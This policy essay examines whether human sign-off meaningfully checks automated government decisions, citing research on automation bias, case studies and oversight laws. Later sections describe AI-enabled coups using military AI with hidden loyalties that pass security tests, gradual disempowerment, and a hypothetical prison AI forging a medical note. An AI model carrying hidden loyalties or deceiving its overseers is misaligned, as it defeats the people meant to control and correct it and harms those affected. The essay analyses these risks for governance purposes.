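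Part of that saving comes from the 15,000 people who did not ask. Some of them knew the refusal was right. Others did not understand the letter, were ill, or assumed that a computer does not make mistakes. Robodebt is a warning, because hundreds of thousands of people paid demands that had no lawful basis. If an official sees every case at the start, protection does not depend on the applicant's confidence or education.

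Both designs cause delays for some people. If everyone can insist on a human from the beginning, those who do may wait months while others get an answer in a minute, and the wait is hardest on people who need the money soonest. With a right to appeal, most people get a quick answer, but anyone the software wrongly refuses has to wait again for the appeal.

A middle option is to let software approve claims by itself but have an official consider every refusal before it takes effect. In the example this would take 20,000 hours, or about twelve staff, which is a fifth of the staff time needed to decide every claim by hand. It would protect people who never complain. Aziz Huq considers a similar rule and objects that reviewers who see only refusals can only make mistakes in the applicants' favour, at the expense of other needy people. This objection is fair where the budget is fixed, but weaker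 where the law grants each person a benefit regardless of how many others qualify.

The greater risk is that reviewers who see twenty refusals a day stop reading them. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, doubts that people can oversee algorithms as well as the law expects. Appeals reduce this risk because the applicant has usually pointed to something specific that the reviewer must answer.

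The best arrangement therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do before anyone corrects it. For a €5 library fee, a free appeal is enough. Where a wrong decision could leave someone without a home, income or medical care, an official should review the refusal before it takes effect, and the person should still be able to contest it. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) to require a hearing before a state could cut off welfare payments. If Ortega keeps his $1,400 a month until an official has heard him, any delay by the agency costs it money instead of him.

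## Does human sign-off change what the machine decided?

Having an official check each refusal before it takes effect helps claimants only if the official can tell which refusals are wrong. Most laws on automated decisions assume officials can. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, checked this assumption against research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that it is usually false.

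### What oversight policies ask of people

Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk-assessment tools. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. An agency can formally satisfy such a rule by adding an employee who clicks "approve". The English cases on rubber-stamping suggest that a court may reject this, but only if someone brings a case.

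Another fourteen documents rely on the official's freedom to override the algorithm. Green argues that people tend to use this freedom badly. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. London police officers using live facial recognition instead trusted the system too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

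The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely, but their conditions resemble those in the British data-protection regulator's draft guidance. Green finds that even these conditions do not reliably help. For example, explanations meant to help reviewers understand a system can make them trust a wrong recommendation more. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose worse treatments when the software gave wrong advice with a simple, readable explanation.

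Green also argues that oversight rules make governments more willing to use poor systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that an offender will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

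Agencies can also promote a system's accuracy and then, when criticized, cite human review to play down its influence. Austria's employment service promoted its software for jobseekers as objective and precise, then told critics it was only a "second opinion" that a human would review.

Much of Green's evidence, like Aziz Huq's, is about predictions rather than facts an official can check, so his conclusion is less certain for Anna Reed's housing benefit than for bail.

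### Blame for the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described another effect of putting a person beside a machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her cases was the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over an aircraft in trouble. People are bad at taking control at the last minute, yet public discussion of such accidents tends to concentrate on the operators' mistakes.

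In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Federal investigators criticised both the driver and Uber, which had not adequately ensured that its drivers were paying attention, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

Green found the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the detective because they chose to use the system.

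The detective still had a duty to check the match, and a rule that excused her would leave the suspect worse off. But requiring a human officeholder to decide can easily create such a crumple zone, because it identifies a junior official as the person who decided even if her superiors chose the software, set her targets and gave her a minute per file. Bovens's idea of accountability fits this case only if the forum also questions those superiors.

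### How Polish caseworkers used their final say

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. People in the third profile could apply for very little. A caseworker entered answers to a questionnaire, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8. The caseworker had the final say but changed fewer than 4% of the profiles.

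A low override rate does not prove that staff were rubber-stamping. If the software had been right 97% of the time, careful reviewers would have changed about 3% of its results. In Poland, however, 44% of staff said the system was useless in their everyday work, according to an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that caseworkers who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to override it, partly because of national policy and how job centres were run.

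The EDPS paper lists some of these reasons. Advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override the software. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. The software also required advisers to give a written justification only when they disagreed with it. Agreeing was therefore quicker and safer, even when an adviser thought the result was wrong.

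Some caseworkers adjusted the answers they entered so that the software produced the profile they wanted. The statistics counted these cases as agreement, so the override rate understates how much caseworkers influenced the results. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that some clerks adjusted profiles to match what the unemployed person expected, while for many others the computer was the "definitive decision-maker". This workaround may have helped jobseekers with sympathetic caseworkers, but it left no recorded reasons that a manager or court could examine.

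The labour ministry had far more influence. It calibrated the formula so that 20% of unemployed people would fall into the first profile, 60% into the second and 20% into the third. In 2015 it changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15% without telling the public. It estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people, or hundreds of thousands. This one adjustment therefore changed more results than all the caseworkers' open overrides. A rule that gives caseworkers the final say does not control decisions like this.

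Human oversight did not end the scheme either. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the system could use, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The government abandoned profiling a year later.

### Sixty-seven seconds per case

Some invented figures show what a heavy workload does to review. Suppose one officer signs 400 recommendations in a 7.5-hour day.

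1. The day has 7.5 × 3,600 = 27,000 seconds, which leaves 67.5 seconds per case if she never takes a break.
2. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, she receives 20 wrong ones.
3. If she catches a fifth of those, she corrects 4.
4. The other 16 go out with her signature.

Giving each case six minutes would take 40 hours, so the office would need more than five officers instead of one. Many agencies buy software to avoid hiring the extra officers.

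The office's records would show that the officer overrode 4 of 400 recommendations, or 1%. They would look the same if the software had made only 4 mistakes and she had caught them all. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to check how many of the recommendations she approved were wrong. A claimant who receives one of the 16 bad letters cannot do this, and her letter says that an official considered her case.

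### Do people follow a machine too readily?

Human sign-off can fail when officials sign without reading, and also when they reject good advice. Several experiments have found that people ignore good advice at least as often as they accept bad advice.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people deferred to the algorithm no more than to the expert. The result was the same in the second, with 904, but participants were also more likely to follow a prediction, from either source, when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence.

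The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found neither general automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had recently become alert to such bias because of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The result is encouraging, but that alertness may not last. The comparison with a human expert also limits the experiments, because someone who trusts both the algorithm and the expert too much would show no automation bias.

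The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose which applicant to hire or lend to in each of twelve pairs, and earned more for choosing well. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or played a game about repaying money.

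About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The professionals knew which AI they had, but they followed the discriminatory one as readily as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

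This modest influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, partly because people overrode it in favour of applicants they already preferred. In interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. An agency that wants fair results therefore has to choose a fair system, because it cannot count on its staff to correct an unfair one.

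*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) had similar results with a larger sample of the general public. It compared 1,592 members of the American public with West Point cadets. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets did not seem any better at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

People seem to rely more heavily on language models, which can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with training in AI, to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the suggestions. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether a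 chatbot answered correctly. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when the chatbot was wrong.

None of the participants was a caseworker handling a real claimant's file, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The experiments still support a narrower version of Green's argument. People do not always follow a machine's advice, but they often struggle to tell good advice from bad, and a rule that only tells them to be more sceptical would lead them to reject more of both.

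### When reviewers catch the errors

The best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. Software shows them a score for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault made some of these scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

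Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions at the same hotline. If staff had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the rates at which they selected Black and white children for investigation would have been 20%. The staff reduced it to 9%. They told the researchers they looked at the whole situation and allowed for things the algorithm could not take into account.

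These workers had information the score lacked, because they had spoken to the person who reported the concern. Such information also seems to matter in American bail decisions. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and seemed to make better use of relevant facts it did not have. An official who sees only the data the software has already processed has much less chance of improving on its result.

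According to *Computer Says No* (2021), accountability also reduces automation bias, because people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and use more information. This is a reason to require an officeholder rather than just any human. But the Polish caseworkers were accountable mainly for disagreeing with the software. Accountability is likely to improve review only if an official can also get into trouble for approving a bad recommendation and has enough time to notice the problem.

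### Remedies in law and how well they work

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems that authorities use for public benefits, policing and asylum. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse the system's output, and stop it. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in these fields.

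Reviewers need the power to reject an output, but the Polish caseworkers had it and seldom used it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, since Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's results. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that both laws pay too little attention to the quality of oversight.

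Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. With the invented figures above, two reviewers who each miss 80% of errors independently would both miss 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them, so about 13 of 20 errors would get through instead of 16. The improvement would be smaller if both looked at the same misleading picture, or if each relied on the other to be careful. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, border control, migration and asylum, the fields in which a false match can do the most harm. Nobody appears to have tested the two-person rule.

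Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. Federal agencies complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision. This avoids wasting officials' time on trivial matters. However, the directive does not regulate how well the human decides, so an officer with 67.5 seconds per case could comply.

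Green wants agencies to track overrides, for instance to check whether staff treat racial groups differently. Such records are useful, but a target for overrides would be a mistake, because staff could meet it by changing results at random. Requiring staff to explain only their disagreements can also do harm. In an experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) with 2,784 participants, people who had to correct the AI errors they flagged became more likely to accept wrong suggestions. It would be better to require brief reasons for a random sample of approvals too.

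An agency could measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to their queue and withdrawing them before any letter goes out. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. If officers catch 4 of 20 planted errors, their managers know that the signature offers little protection.

The EDPS paper recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time, and research linking time pressure to overreliance on software supports this. A legal limit on caseloads would let a court or union enforce that advice. But the right limit would depend on the work, and researchers have tested time pressure in general more than any specific limit.

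Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge imaginary defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before forming their own judgement. Green also considers it promising to have officials decide before seeing the advice. This takes more of an official's time, because she has to judge the whole case herself. An office could do this for 20 of its 400 daily cases and compare the results, which would also help show how often the software is wrong.

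Green proposes that agencies test human oversight of an algorithm instead of assuming it works. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. The agency would then run experiments on how people use the system, first with members of the public, who are easier to recruit, and then with the staff who would do the job. It could adopt the system only if these tests suggested that decisions would improve, and it would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

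The public or an elected body would also have to approve the agency's report. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Walter (2023) similarly argues that the AI Act should rely on human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the particular case.

This remedy is the most convincing because it addresses the decisions that matter most. Polish officials would have had to defend their fixed proportions in public before any caseworker saw a profile. But an agency that wants to save money may design an easy test, and it would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier replaced the model. None of the policies in Green's survey required such tests before use. The individual experiments are well established, but the whole procedure, with public approval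 at the end, is still a proposal.

### When the machine is better than its reviewer

The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the same operator to check the machine's work.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to beat both when humans were more accurate than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) found that doctors who could use a language model scored 76% on difficult diagnoses, hardly more than the 74% scored by doctors without it. The model alone scored about 16 percentage points higher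 than the doctors without it.

The invented office shows why a better machine makes review harder to justify. The officer corrects 4 of the 20 wrong recommendations, but she also has the chance to spoil the 380 correct ones. If she wrongly changes more than 4 of those, or about one in 95, the office would make fewer mistakes without her. In general, review reduces errors only if

*c × e > s × (1 − e)*

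where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *s* is the share of its correct results that she spoils. If the machine's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and she still catches a fifth of its errors, she can afford to spoil only about one correct result in 495.

Green accepts part of this. He would rely mainly on the algorithm where a decision needs little discretion and tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy, because too much human involvement could make decisions worse. He would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly or entirely to humans, even if the algorithm is good, because he argues that algorithms cannot adapt to unusual circumstances. That reason is weaker for language models.

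The formula also works only if every case has a correct answer. Anna Reed either earned more than the income limit or didn't, but there may be no correct answer to whether her hardship is exceptional, at least until a court or the council has settled what "exceptional" means. Nobody can therefore say that the software is "more accurate" about her hardship, and an official who disagrees with it on that question may be exercising the discretion that the statute gave the council.

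For questions of fact, the official's time would often be better spent finding information that the software lacks. An office could send her the cases in which documents conflict or a claimant has raised something new, and let software approve the rest. The Allegheny hotline used its staff this way, and they did well because they had information that the software lacked.

People who value human decisions for reasons other than accuracy can accept some extra mistakes in exchange for having a person decide. But an officer who signs 400 recommendations a day can hardly commit herself to each one as Tasioulas expects a judge to do. Her mistakes would still harm claimants, who wouldn't get a decision that anyone had really made.

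## Do these rules stop a few people from ruling through AI?

Most human-officeholder requirements bar rule by machines but still allow a few people to rule through AI. They require a human to decide, or to answer for the decision, so a single minister who directs a million AI agents can satisfy them. They take no account of how many people know what the government is doing and could object. An official who signs 400 recommendations a day may protect claimants very little, but she is at least one more such person.

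Some rules keep up the number of officials as a side effect. If an official has to examine every refusal of a benefit, an agency that refuses many claims needs many officials. But an Australian deeming clause requires only one secretary, and the Albanian decree on Diella put one man in charge of the program. Rules about decisions in individual cases also leave out much of what a government might do to keep power, such as watching its opponents, flooding the internet with propaganda or breaking into computers.

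### Why rulers have needed people who can refuse

In September 1972 John Dean, a White House lawyer, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of several hundred people who worked for or supported President Richard Nixon's election opponent. The White House wanted the tax service to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. Nixon could have replaced both men, but it would have been hard to do so unnoticed in the middle of an election campaign.

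*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of dependence more generally. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of the army, the police, other security forces and the bureaucracy, and their staff may refuse. Workers outside government can also resist, which makes a coup less profitable.

Officials can resist an order without openly refusing it, by delaying, misreading it, resigning or talking to a journalist. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists reasons American officials sometimes resist: the law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president may prosecute those who did break it, and officials have their own moral and political commitments. Conscientious insiders exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. By default, an AI system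 in the same job would have none of these reasons to resist, and its developers would design it to keep government secrets.

### How AI could make them unnecessary

**Control from the top.** The American law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, argues that the real limits on presidents have been practical rather than constitutional. A president has attention for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, while nearly 3 million federal employees decide everything else. Career officials can slow down an order they dislike, or may simply not know what the president wants. In Rozenshtein's *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), AI removes this limit by acting as a "cognitive proxy" for the president:

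1. The White House trains a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts.
2. Agencies run every memo, agenda and recommendation through the model.
3. The model predicts what the president would think about matters he has never considered, such as a rule on wetland permits.
4. The president's staff check a few of these predictions with him and correct the model.

The officials would all keep their jobs and could still sign decisions, so this arrangement could satisfy every rule that requires a human officeholder. Rozenshtein's evidence that it has begun is weaker. In early 2025 a White House cost-cutting team used a language model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them resignation on favourable terms. Sorting emails is very different from imitating a president's judgement, but it shows that a government can now read its own staff's messages in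 bulk.

Rozenshtein describes four other ways AI strengthens presidents: more frequent emergencies, mass government messaging, secret security systems that act too fast for oversight, and the enforcement of every law against everyone. Immigration officers, for example, are too few to pursue every visitor who has overstayed a visa, so they have to set priorities. If an AI system identifies all of these visitors and issues the orders, officers no longer need to set priorities, and people face penalties that Congress set on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases.

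DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, replies that the greater risk is a single model inside the Oval Office. This model would bring information up to the president through a set of AI agents, perhaps one for each department, rather than send his views down to the agencies. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, points out that most limits on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. He asks whether the Constitution requires a president to keep exercising independent judgement, and whether agents that replaced the cabinet would count as officers.

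No court has answered those questions, and outsiders would struggle to find out whether a president had stopped thinking for himself. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson sees no simple way to monitor this. She says in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026) that the more important people's decisions are, the more they need to be part of a network that holds them to account. A human cabinet is part of that network. Its members can compare notes, resign and later testify about what the president knew.

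**A sudden seizure of power.** *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) considers how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to overthrow a democracy. Coups have always needed supporters, above all in the army. Political leaders could avoid this by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots, so that they pass every security test but later obey someone other than their official commanders. A small group could also keep exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking.

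Rules requiring human officeholders fail if the AI is secretly loyal to someone else, even when every officeholder is honest. The law may require a human general to command the robots, and that general may be loyal, but robots secretly loyal to the head of the company that made them would follow the general's orders only until the company's head wanted something else.

**A slow loss of influence.** *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that citizens could lose influence over the state without anyone plotting to seize power. States have had to take some care of their people because they need workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights, and even totalitarian regimes need people to staff their police. If AI systems do most of the work, fund the state through taxes on their profits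 and run its security forces, a government will have much less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

Each government has ordinary reasons to automate its work, since automation saves money and rival states are doing the same. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. Kulveit and colleagues compare states in this future with those that live on oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens.

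The comparison supports only a tendency. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast a government's financial need for its people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Rozenshtein's argument does not depend on that assumption, because he thinks existing AI is good enough for most of what he describes.

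### How much protection do numbers give?

A simple model shows why the number of officials could matter so much. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of *n* officials, and each refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that they all comply is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose each official has only a 1% chance of refusing:

- With 500 officials, the probability is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.
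- With 5 officials, it is 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

If software replaces 495 of the 500 people, an order that would almost certainly have failed will probably succeed, even though the remaining five are no more obedient than before.

However, the model exaggerates how much protection comes from having more officials. Officials do not decide independently, because they share superiors, training and legal advice. Suppose that nine times out of ten a reassuring legal opinion persuades all of them to comply, and that the tenth time each independently refuses with a probability of 10%. Each official still refuses 1% of the time on average. But all 500 now comply about 90% of the time, compared with 96% for a group of five, so the extra 495 people add very little protection. Officials' influence on each other can also make refusal more likely, because one public refusal can give others the courage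 to follow.

A leader can also replace people who refuse. Suppose the leader can replace each of them once, with someone who also has a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that both people refuse is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and the chance of getting all 500 posts to comply rises from 0.7% to about 95%.

In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. But the refusals caused such anger that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August.

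Many orders can succeed even if some officials refuse. If each of 500 officials independently has a 1% chance of refusing, an order that needs 490 of them to obey will succeed about 99% of the time. The historian Christopher Browning describes a real case in *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion of nearly 500 men told them to murder the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, in Poland, and offered to excuse anyone who did not feel able to. About a dozen men accepted. Others dropped out during the day, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people.

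The formula is more realistic for leaks, because one leak is enough to expose an order. If 500 people know about an unlawful order and each has an independent 1% chance of telling a journalist, the chance that it stays secret is again 0.7%. A large staff may therefore be better at exposing abuses than at stopping them, though exposure helps only if courts, journalists or voters can still act on it.

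### When officials are the obstacle

Officials often carry out unlawful orders, as they did under Robodebt, and the police battalion is an extreme case. Resistance by officials to a tyrant may therefore be too rare to count on.

Officials also obstruct lawful reforms. In the 1950s and early 1960s, registrars in parts of the American South used their discretion to keep Black citizens off the electoral roll, until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 let the federal government send examiners to register them. A system that applied the law would have been far better than those registrars. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* endorses the broader complaint that the federal bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to dismiss. As its headline suggests, automation may not fix these problems. By April 2026, federal agencies had reported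 3,611 uses of AI, about half of them in operation or on trial.

Obedience can also be defended on democratic grounds, because voters choose a president or a parliament but not the officials who might quietly delay the winner's programme. The US Supreme Court has reasoned that presidents should control the executive because the whole nation elects them. Rozenshtein points out that, by this reasoning, software that copies the president's preferences into every decision would be the height of democratic accountability. He considers that conclusion absurd and the Court's reasoning poor. German lawyers who worry about the chain of legitimacy might find it harder to object, since obedient software can strengthen part of that chain.

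The argument for obedience applies only to lawful orders. Voters give a president the powers of the office, and those powers do not include ordering tax investigations of the president's opponents. But officials' habits of delay and discretion, which protect people against unlawful orders, also frustrate lawful ones. A good safeguard would make unlawful orders harder to carry out without giving every official a veto over policy.

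### Staffing, signatures and tenure

A legislature could require a minimum number of human officials in bodies such as the police, the tax service or the army. Other fields already have such minimums. California, for instance, requires at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care. A minimum is easy to check, and it would preserve officials' ability to leak information and delay orders, which no other rule protects. If each official independently had a 1% chance of refusing an order, an agency would need about 230 officials for a 90% chance that at least one refused.

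But a minimum headcount is also easy to evade. A government could meet it with people who have no access to the important systems and are never asked to do anything they might refuse. It could also hire its own supporters, leave posts vacant or declare an emergency. A useful law would have to specify what the officials do, for example that no one may make an arrest or open a tax investigation unless one of them has seen the evidence. Employing these officials would also be expensive, so legislatures would be tempted to lower the minimum every time the software improved.

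**Several signatures.** A law could require officers appointed by different bodies to approve the gravest decisions. Search warrants already work roughly like this, because the police must persuade a judge they did not choose. The model shows why this may be more effective than a large staff. Suppose three officers each have a 50% chance of refusing an unlawful order, because they do not owe their posts to the person who gives it. All three will sign only 12.5% of the time. Matching that would take about 207 officials who each have a 1% chance of refusing.

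Requiring three officers to sign a decision works only if they are independent of one another. A leader who stays in power long enough may come to appoint all three, or may fill vacancies with temporary officials. Albania's two-signature rule for cabinet acts, for example, is a weak check on a prime minister who can choose and replace ministers. Signatures also add no protection when officers approve papers they have not read, as reviewers with long queues often do. The requirement is best kept for a few decisions, such as using the army at home or giving an AI system access to citizens' private messages.

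Officials can refuse orders more easily if they won't lose their jobs for it. The loyalty bond of German career civil servants partly provides this protection, and American law forbids agencies to punish employees for refusing to break the law. Protected tenure is more precise than staffing levels because it can protect officials who refuse unlawful orders without protecting those who are idle.

Governments have found several ways around these rules. Driesen's *The Unitary Executive Theory in Comparative Context* criticises both sides of the American debate about presidential control for ignoring other countries' experience. In 2012, for example, Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out roughly a tenth of them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the change that November, but many of the judges never got their old posts back.

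In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Supreme Court has increasingly favoured a president's power to dismiss officials, which limits what Congress can do about such dismissals.

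AI adds a less visible way to get around a protected official. A government can leave her in her post, with her salary and title, and send her work to a model. She keeps the right to refuse unlawful orders, but those orders go to the model instead.

### Human control of nuclear launch

American law already calls for human involvement in one kind of order, the use of nuclear weapons. In its defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use them. The provision also covers the checks that show an order is genuine, according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the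 Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

Unlike most human-officeholder rules, this one protects people below the person in charge. A president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, but other people have to pass on the order and launch the missiles, and they could in principle refuse. The president alone would satisfy a rule that only required a human to decide.

Requiring people to carry out a nuclear launch order offers limited protection in practice, because the armed forces select and train them to act on a valid order within minutes. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major in training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

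The provision also has little legal force, because AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives its heading as "Sense of Congress", a form legislators use to express an opinion. The provision does not specify how many people must take part, so one officer might be enough. A Senate bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* would go further and prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement, and the use of AI to track people in the United States without an individual legal basis.

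Congress may include some limits on military AI in the defence act for 2027. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the act (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). That month the Center for American Progress urged Congress to make the final limits strong (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

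### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If software replaces officials, its designers could try to give it an official's duty to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues call systems without such a duty "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when getting caught would harm the person they serve. A law-following AI would refuse to break the law even if nobody would ever find out. The law would impose duties on it directly, without giving it rights or making it a legal person.

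A hypothetical prison case illustrates the need for these requirements. A prisoner must take a medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay. But if an AI system runs the prison and forges the note, he may have nobody to sue. The software is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the medical staff were deceived, and in some states the state is immune.

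One answer would be to require a human warden. O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule out banning AI agents from some government work, but they doubt a broad ban is wise because it would deprive citizens of better services, foreign rivals might not follow it, and governments may need trusted AI to supervise other AI. They would instead exclude AI systems from certain government roles unless someone has shown that those systems rigorously follow the law.

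The proposal's main advantage is that it does not depend on large numbers of people. It also stops unlawful acts before they happen, which matters because suing the government afterwards often fails. At a 2025 workshop, few participants disputed that the threat of a lawsuit would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

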